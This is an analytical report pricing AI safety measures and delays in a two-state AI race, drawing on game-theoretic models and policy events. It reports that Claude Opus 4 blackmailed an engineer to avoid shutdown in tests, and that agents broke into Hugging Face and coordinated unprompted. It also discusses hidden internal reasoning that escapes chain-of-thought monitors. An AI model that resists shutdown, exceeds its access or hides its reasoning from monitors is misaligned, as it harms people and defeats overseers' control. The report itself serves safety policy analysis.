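In Gan's model, a state with as many chips as the leader can cover six months of progress in 4.4 months because growing computing power doubles research capacity every year. The leader did its last six months of work with less capacity than it has today. At today's capacity the same work would take about 5.1 months, and the trailing state's capacity also grows while it catches up, which shortens the time to 4.4 months.

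The gap is wider still for a leader that slows down without stopping. Against the rival in the top row, it could spread the 18 months of development in Gan's model over almost 47 and still finish first. For the rival in the bottom row, the same equations give

2^(t/12) = 1 + 1.828 + 0.293

where 1.828 stands for the work the leader has to do and 0.293 for the six months of work by which the rival is behind. The rival finishes after 19.7 months. The leader can therefore afford a delay of about 29 months in one case and less than two in the other.

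A state should therefore worry more about leaks than delay if its rival mostly copies, and more about delay if its rival has plenty of chips. It is hard to tell which kind of rival a state faces. Anthropic says Chinese companies are rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic is well placed to notice copying of its own models, but it competes with these companies and wants tighter export controls. Tracking how quickly Chinese models improve in months when no new American model appears would give a better estimate of how much they depend on copying.

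A leader that has room for a long delay shouldn't necessarily use all of it. If it slows as far as it can without losing to the copying rival, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world falls only from 80% to 72%, because the rival is still going at full speed. In that comparison, the safest constant share of the leader's chips to use for research is 2.5%, which lowers the chance to 57%.

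The timing of a delay also matters. Gan tests a cap on the leader's monthly risk and a rule that the leader's researchers use only older models. Both make the leader's programme safer, but the cap raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and the rule raises it to 87%. They delay the leader mostly near the end, when systems are most dangerous, and the rival's unrestrained system then catches up. As with Gan's other results, the ranking deserves more attention than the percentages.

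### Whether the United States can afford delay

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He was worried because AI had begun to speed up its own development since the summer, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had acted together in ways nobody asked for. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and finally governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

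Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordination would let American companies take that time without losing the country's lead. But by his own figure, they are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of China. A delay of one or two years would use up that lead unless China also slowed down or had too few chips to take advantage. Amodei therefore also asks Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

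The November sequel is firmer about China. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. The sequel proposes a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and still supports the export controls. Someone who believes authoritarian states must not be first will count delay as a serious loss, so Amodei's willingness to accept some delay suggests either great concern about the risk or confidence that the lead is safe.

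Parrack is more optimistic about what the country can give up. He defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to use AI. He assumes this would be safer and asks only whether it would harm American security.

One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. That is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed follows this rule, the American laboratory could match its counterpart's speed with 29% of its research chips. With twice its counterpart's chips, it would do research 1.4 times as fast and still have 43% of its own chips left for safety and security. But the Chinese laboratory would still benefit from copying, so the American one would need some of that extra speed to keep its lead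 from shrinking.

The same chips also run finished models. Parrack argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could put about nine times as many AI workers as China into its economy and armed forces. If China used half its computing power for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else.

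Parrack adds that a steadier pace might not cause any delay, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. That may be true, but only if going more slowly would have prevented those setbacks.

The paper lists three objections, and each has some force.

**China might pool its chips when American companies can't.** Four Chinese laboratories of the size in Parrack's comparison would together have slightly more computing power than the American one. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that concentrated computing power matters more than national totals. It judged that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which then used about 100,000. But it expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, and at that scale pooling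 may not be enough.

**Export controls might fail.** If the United States doubled its stock of chips while China added half as many new chips as the United States did, the American advantage would fall from 9-to-1 to about 3.3-to-1. This is a real possibility. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes American policy as at a crossroads between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects something in between.

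**The United States might lose its lead by accident.** Nobody knows the size of the lead to within a few months, so a government that tried to use half of it on safety could use it all. Parrack's point about AI workers would then apply only in some races. Nine times as many workers would be a huge advantage in a slow economic contest, but might not help at all if a rival reached a sudden takeoff first.

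Critics in Washington say slowing down would give China the advantage. Qi cites Reuters reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable but thought it important to stay ahead. Johnson objects to a complete halt, which Amodei also opposes. The objection is weaker against a slowdown, because a leader with many more chips can slow down considerably and remain ahead. An essay in Lawfare describes as a fallacy the broader assumption that any rule America imposes on itself must make it lose ground to China.

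The United States can probably tolerate a slowdown of some months, as long as it keeps most of its advantage in chips and no sudden takeoff is close. The case for a slowdown of one or two years is much weaker, because it depends on China getting most of its progress from copying, and nobody has measured how much of that progress comes from copying.

### How the race looks from China

Chinese officials and commentators mostly treated Amodei's plan as an attempt to keep China behind. The commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper good global governance of AI.

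The scholars and industry experts the Global Times interviewed made more specific arguments. Xiang Ligang, who follows telecoms policy, pointed out that Amodei eventually wants China's cooperation but also wants to restrict its access to chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thought zero-sum thinking would split the global supply chain and called for the major economies to coordinate. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, predicted in mid-September that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

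Ma was at least partly wrong, since ten weeks later Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run. Xiang's criticism is harder to answer. The export controls that make the plan feasible for Washington also make it unattractive to Beijing. A state newspaper chose whom to interview for all these views, and it probably left out Chinese experts who would welcome a slowdown. China's security minister warned about threats from AI the same month.

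Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten China with throttling to get a mutual deal. Gan's model of a mutual pause suggests how much an unequal position could matter. If an open race would give each side half the control over the future, the pause is supportable for 18.9 months. That falls to 10.8 months if the leader would get 55%, and to 2.9 months if it would get 60%. The trailing state has more reason to cheat because it gains less from a pause that preserves its smaller share.

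In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer suggests that Beijing's rejection reflects current politics and that China may reconsider as its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

### What falling behind does to people

All of this assumes that states weigh costs calmly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence about how people behave when they are losing a race. It analysed the choices of 338 people who played in 172 pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

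Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback, which could happen only if that player won or tied. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held. Players chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The findings about position in the race come from later, exploratory analysis.

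The clearest of these results is that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe rose by 80–90% if the opponent had just chosen it, which would turn a 50% chance into about 65%. Falling behind had a smaller effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn 50% into 57%. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, falling behind did not make another Unsafe choice more likely.

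The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence. The experiment gives stronger evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness than that they panic when losing. Its players were also individuals facing setbacks that affected only themselves, whereas a government has advisers and an AI catastrophe could harm everyone.

A shared catastrophe may change the calculation, though theorists disagree about how. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference once a race is under way. In a simple version of the argument, the first state to deploy a powerful system gains V, and the system has a probability p of causing a disaster that inflicts a loss of D on each state.

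- If a state deploys first, it can expect V − pD.
- If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −pD.

The difference is V no matter how large D is, so the state deploys. Tan adds that smaller disasters will not stop the race either, because the prize for winning remains.

The result depends on the rival's system being just as dangerous. If waiting would lower the probability of disaster from p to q, perhaps because the rival would feel less pressure to skimp on safety, the advantage of deploying becomes V − (p − q)D. With V = 10, p = 20% and q = 15%, the state should wait if D is more than 200. Tan also cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who find that mutual restraint can be stable when states choose before the race starts and the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first.

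In Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) model, which Gan describes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever if that risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace.

That last finding seems to conflict with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result that knowing the teams' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. The difference may arise because the teams in their model choose how careful to be only once, whereas firms that can keep adjusting their speed need to see whether the other is holding back. If so, publishing capabilities would do more harm in a race without rules and more good once the rivals have agreed to slow down.

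### What the White House Accord reveals

A government's choices can show how it weighs these costs. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The Accord creates no legal requirements and sets no limit on how fast companies may develop AI.

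The signatories accepted auditors but set no speed limits, although they knew of that option because Amodei had publicly proposed it 17 days before. Economists would call this a revealed preference. It suggests that the American government minds delay more than it minds letting domestic auditors see how its companies work. That fits the January memo in which the Pentagon ranked slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. This choice doesn't show that Washington would accept foreign inspectors, who could expose far more.

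The omission may matter a great deal. In Gan's model of three competing laboratories, the Accord does not slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speed as before. Audits could lead companies to do more safety work, but even if every laboratory put 25% of its chips into safety, the model's chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. A common limit on research would reduce it to 4.1%, but progress that would otherwise take 18 months would take 69 months.

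Fear of China is only one possible reason for leaving speed out.

The president may not want limits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Someone with that aim might reject limits on the pace of AI development even if China were years behind.

Competition law may also have contributed. Companies that agree to slow down together could face an antitrust case, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. But this explains the companies' caution better than the president's, because the government was present and could have offered to help.

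There was also no agreed way to measure speed. Leicht notes that the industry still had to decide whether a limit should apply to models' capabilities, computing power or the division of resources between research and customers. Companies already know how to hire an auditor, but they had only two and a half weeks to settle this question.

Everyone who signed the Accord had to accept its text, including Nvidia, which sells the chips. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", and it mentions that laws or regulations may follow. A voluntary promise with no penalties is also easy to make, so it is weaker evidence of the signatories' priorities than a binding law would be.

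The Accord is therefore weak evidence that the United States counts delay as its heaviest cost. If Washington legally allowed companies to agree on a pace and they still set no limit, that would rule out the antitrust explanation, but it would be better evidence of the companies' priorities than of the state's. A stronger test of the government's own priorities would be whether the president signed or vetoed a bill with a workable speed limit.

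## Pricing six safety measures for two states

Suppose two states are racing to build the same kind of AI system. The leader is six months ahead and has secret methods its rival wants. The trailing state has a ninth of the leader's chips. It publishes most of its models and methods, so it has few secrets the leader wants, but it hides how many chips it has and where they are.

| Chips | Leader | Trailing state |
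|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 450,000 | 50,000 |
| Safety research | 45,000 | 5,000 |
| Customers, including ministries and armed forces | 405,000 | 45,000 |
| **Total** | **900,000** | **100,000** |

In either state, a frontier training run needs 45,000 chips at once, and essential services need another 35,000. The trailing state can therefore spare 5,000 chips from capability research and 10,000 from those that serve customers, while the leader can spare more than 700,000.

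These numbers are close to those in the real race. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to TIME, and Parrack puts American computing power at nine times China's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so China is unlikely to close the gap soon with its own chips.

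If research speed rises with the square root of the number of chips, the trailing state does research a third as fast as the leader. Since it still keeps pace, the other two thirds of its progress must come from copying. Gan's simple formula multiplies the raw lead by 1.65, giving a catch-up time of 9.9 months. In Gan's fuller model, where computing power keeps growing, rivals like this one need 7.6 to 9.1 months to catch up. The AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year fits a much weaker rival, whose own research matches what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power.

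Suppose also that neither government will accept a safety measure that sets it back by more than a tenth of the catch-up time, or about a month. This limit is a political choice, and a government that feared a catastrophe more than its rival would set it higher.

### Training on written principles

In 2025 Anthropic tested AI models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

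*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train this behaviour out of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. Three tests measured how often the model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when given the chance. The amounts of training text are in tokens, the word fragments that models read.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
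|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row shows the most encouraging result. The model was trained only to give advice in a chat, yet it also behaved better when it had to act for itself. It did better on a broader set of alignment tests than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test.

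Claude drafted the questions and answers, then rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out the rewrite, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably. The largest collection of these texts had more than 300 million tokens. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

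Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. This means little for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic trained it on very similar dilemmas. Anthropic also trained Sonnet 4.5 on them, and it reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues report no capability scores, so the closest measurement of the loss in capability comes from a related method. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and made about 1% of the training text synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. The models chose the misaligned option 9% of the time instead of 45%, and their average score on seven capability tests fell by at most four percentage points.

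If the extra text adds 1% to a training run on 45,000 chips, it uses the equivalent of 450 chips while the run lasts. That is 0.05% of the leader's chips and 0.45% of the trailing state's, because the trailing state has one-ninth as many. The delay should be short, since AI can write the text before the model is ready for it. The table below allows three days for extra tests.

This training takes few resources, but it may not be enough. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter also made the most money. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the training examples (2%) favoured profit over the charter, that fell to 13%, although the model still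 endorsed the charter in conversation about as often.

Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of the leading laboratories. Still, a state that adopts this cheap training should also fund checks on whether the rest of the training rewards the opposite behaviour. These checks should test the model's actions as well as its statements.

### Classifiers, readable reasoning and a six-week test

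**Runtime classifiers** like Anthropic's add about 1% to inference compute, which would take 0.45% of all chips in either state. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for the first version. If refusals are random, they would interrupt about 1% of 20-step tasks. The share would be higher for military work that resembles what the classifiers block. Classifiers delay a launch only if they aren't ready before the model. Anthropic's weren't ready in time this autumn, and some launches had to wait.

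The trailing state's classifiers protect only the models it runs on its own servers, because anyone who downloads its published models can run them without the classifiers.

The effects of **keeping reasoning readable** on compute and capability are uncertain. OpenAI's experiments found slightly lower scores and more computing for each answer, so this estimate assumes it adds 10% to inference compute, which is equivalent to 4.5% of all chips. More readable reasoning does not necessarily make a model less capable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and variable link between the two in small models, although training one model to follow instructions made its reasoning easier to monitor and its performance substantially worse.

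Keeping a model's reasoning readable could come to take up many more chips. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a growing number of methods that let a model reason in internal numbers instead of words, which is more efficient but leaves no text to read. If such a method halved the computing needed for each answer, keeping reasoning readable would take up 22,500 of the trailing state's chips compared with using that method. The leader would give up the same percentage but have far more chips left.

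**A six-week government test** uses very few chips. Suppose nobody, including the developer's own researchers, may use the model until the test ends. Ministries need four weeks to install the model anyway, so the test delays them by only two. The researchers wait the full six weeks. If the new model would make their work 50% faster, in that time they do work that would have taken four weeks with it, so they lose two weeks.

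In the trailing state, the same wait costs only about five days of progress, because two thirds of its progress comes from copying.

The American review is shorter and weaker. It gives the government a voluntary 30-day window and no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the 30 days would overlap with a developer's other preparations.

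### A quarter of all chips for published safety research

The AI Futures Project proposes that American companies devote at least 25% of their computing power to safety research and publish the results. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating computing power to outside safety groups.

The main purpose of publication is to make the rule enforceable. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because much of the work is both and the company knows far more about it. If everything done on those chips becomes public, a company that uses them for capability research pays the full cost and shares the benefit with its competitors. The regulator then mostly has to check that the company published the work.

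Publishing everything could make the research less useful, since companies would avoid running safety experiments on their best systems for fear of giving away the code. The proposal therefore has exceptions:

1. Companies publish the results of all work on the safety chips.
2. They also publish the code, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
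3. Researchers can ask outside auditors to let them withhold more.
4. The auditors see the full records and make sure that any progress in capability still becomes public.

The group would start with a share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability research. Regulators would adjust the rules until the rules produced safety progress without too much capability progress, then raise the share. The group thinks a private version could also work, with auditors judging whether the research is really about safety and how much the company could gain from it.

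Both invented states already use 5% of their chips for safety research, so the starting version requires no extra chips, and its only disadvantage to them is the information that publication reveals. The full version takes another 20% of each state's chips, or 180,000 from the leader and 20,000 from the trailing state.

If the leader takes those chips from customers, its research doesn't slow down. If it takes them from capability research, Gan's model of an 18-month development period gives a three-month delay. In the same model, taking them from customers lowers the global chance of catastrophe during a race from 80% to 57%.

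Publication would help the trailing state copy. If it raised the rate of copying by 10%, it would shorten the catch-up time by about 12 days, which is 10% of the difference between 9.9 and six months. The trailing state would lose almost nothing by publishing its own work.

The AI Futures Project pairs this rule with another, that at least 70% of computing power serve outside customers, which leaves 5% for capability research. Counting only those chips, the leader would have 45,000 on capability research and an unrestrained trailing state would have 50,000, so the trailing state could eventually overtake it. The group assumes, however, that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of chips would. With the equivalent of 90,000 chips, the leader could probably stay ahead. A government should determine whether safety research would help capabilities that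 much before it adopts both rules on its own. The table below covers only the 25% rule.

### Inspectors from the other state

The last measure is a six-month pause in capability research by both states, during which each sends inspectors into the other's data centres. The inspectors can read records of what the chips have done and rerun some of the jobs, which takes perhaps 1% of the chips.

The leader's main worry is that its secret methods will leak. By the earlier estimate, a complete leak would erase about half of a six-month lead. Here it would cut the catch-up time from 9.9 months to 6.2, a loss of 3.7 months. If there is a 50% chance that the inspectors bring the methods home and an 80% chance that their government doesn't already have them, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 3.7, or about 1.5 months.

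The trailing state would reveal how many chips it has and where they are. That could help the leader tighten its export controls or plan an attack, but it can't be converted into months of lead.

### The prices side by side

In the table, M marks a measured figure, E an estimate calculated from measurements, expert judgments or a published model, and A an assumption made for this example. Where the two states' figures differ, the leader's comes first. Days and months under disclosure are the amount of lead lost.

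| Safety measure | Compute cost, as a share of all chips | Calendar cost | Capability cost | Disclosure cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on principles | 0.05% / 0.45% (E) | 3 days (A) | Up to 4 points on general tests, in small models (M) | None (A) |
| Runtime classifiers | 0.45%, from 1% of inference (M) | None if ready in time (A) | 0.05% of requests refused (M) | None (A) |
| Readable reasoning | 4.5% (A) | None (A) | Slightly lower test scores (M) | None if only monitors see it (A) |
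| Six-week test | Under 0.1% (E) | 14 days / 5 days of progress (A) | None unless the test finds a fault (A) | 2 days / none (A) |
| 25% rule | 20% (A) | None if customers supply the chips (E) | Already counted as chips | 12 days / none (A) |
| Inspection during a pause | 1% (A) | 6 months for both, so no change in the lead (A) | Already counted as delay | 1.5 months / location and number of chips (A) |

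Only four of the table's entries are measurements, and none of them concerns delay or disclosure. The table is therefore most reliable on the two least burdensome measures. For inspection, the most contentious measure, it mainly shows which assumptions an official would have to defend.

### Verdicts

| Safety measure | Leader, six months ahead | Leader, two months ahead | Trailing state |
|---|---|---|---|
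| Training on principles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runtime classifiers | Yes | Yes | Only for models on its own servers |
| Readable reasoning | Yes | Yes, with chips from customers | Yes, for now |
| Six-week test | Yes | No | Yes |
| 25% rule | Yes, starting at 5% | Yes, starting at 5% | Only at 5% |
| Inspectors who can read job records | No | No | Probably |
| Inspectors who check only the hardware | Yes | No | Probably |

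Both states should train their models on written principles, since this takes few chips and little time and reveals nothing. Each state should first measure how much performance its models lose on the state's own tasks.

Only the leader can spare enough chips for the full **25% rule**. After moving 180,000 chips to safety research, it still has 225,000 for customers, five times as many as the trailing state has today. The trailing state would need 20,000 chips but can spare only 15,000, so it would have to give up either its next frontier training run or some essential services. Waiting for more chips may not help much, because frontier training runs are growing too. The starting version suits the trailing state well, since it takes no extra chips and the leader would publish nine times as much research.

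**Inspection** shows that the compute a measure takes is a poor guide to whether it is acceptable. It takes 1% of the chips, less than a quarter of what readable reasoning takes, but the leader refuses it because inspectors could carry off methods worth a month and a half of lead. If there were an even chance that the rival had already stolen the methods, the expected loss would fall to 0.9 months, just inside the leader's limit.

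The leader should look for a narrower inspection before giving up on a pause. In Gan's model, a 12-month mutual pause with continued safety research lowers the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%. Inspectors could instead count the chips and check that the links between them are too slow for a large training run. If this inspection had a 5% chance of exposing the leader's methods, the expected loss would be about four days. The inspection would miss small secret experiments, but a six-month pause leaves a cheating rival too little time to catch up.

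The trailing state has less to fear from inspectors, and a pause would free 50,000 research chips, some of which could go to safety research. Gan finds that a verified promise by both states to do equal amounts of safety research extends the time an agreement can hold, from 18.9 months to 25.5 in the main example. Matching the leader's present 45,000 safety chips would normally take nearly half of the trailing state's stock. During a pause, the trailing state could match them with the freed chips and take none from customers. The verdict is only "probably" because its government may care more about hiding how many chips it has than about these benefits.

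Each verdict covers one measure. If the leader adopted every measure it accepts, including the narrow inspection, it would lose about five weeks of lead, or less if some delays overlapped. A government should therefore limit the combined loss as well as the loss from each measure.

### If the lead is only two months

If the raw lead is two months and everything else stays the same, the catch-up time falls from 9.9 months to 3.3, a tenth of which is ten days, and two of the leader's verdicts change.

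The leading state now refuses the six-week test because it would lose 14 days of research, which exceeds the limit. With a four-week test it would lose a little over nine days, which is barely within the limit even with no allowance for a leak. The trailing state can still accept the six-week test because it would lose only five days.

The leader also refuses the narrow inspection. A trailing state that cheated from the first day could draw level after 3.3 months, well before a six-month pause ended. In Gan's main example, monitoring is worthwhile only if the window is at least 6.9 months, or 3.45 months even if monitoring is half as burdensome. A three-month pause might still be possible, since the leader would restart before a cheating rival caught up.

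Readable reasoning remains acceptable only if the chips it needs come from those used to serve customers. Taking them from research would delay the leader by about 16 days, which is acceptable with a six-month lead but not with a two-month lead. The 25% rule remains acceptable on the same condition, and the lead lost through its disclosures falls to about four days because there is less of a lead to lose.

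The verdicts for the trailing state stay the same, because its main limit is the number of chips it can spare, and being closer to the leader doesn't give it more chips.

### How to spot a misleading table

Each measure should be compared with what the two states already do. They already use 5% of their compute for safety research, so the 25% rule takes a further 20% of their compute, not 25%. Similarly, counting the government test as a six-week delay for ministries leaves out the four weeks they need for installation anyway.

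A table of these measures should count each loss only once. The 25% rule takes 180,000 chips from the leader's customers, which is 44% of the chips that serve them. Listing the chips under compute and the poorer service under capability would count that loss twice. Adding a three-month delay would also be wrong, because the delay would follow only if the chips came from research instead. The table should therefore include at most one of these three entries.

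**A single total is unreliable.** Foreign inspection uses fewer chips than readable reasoning, so it would rank better on chips alone, but the leader should accept readable reasoning and refuse inspectors who can read its records. A total in months would have to leave out the location of the trailing state's chips or give it a made-up number. Totals also hide how weak some of the entries are. Adding the measured 0.45% for classifiers to the assumed 4.5% for readable reasoning gives 4.95%, which is mostly a guess.
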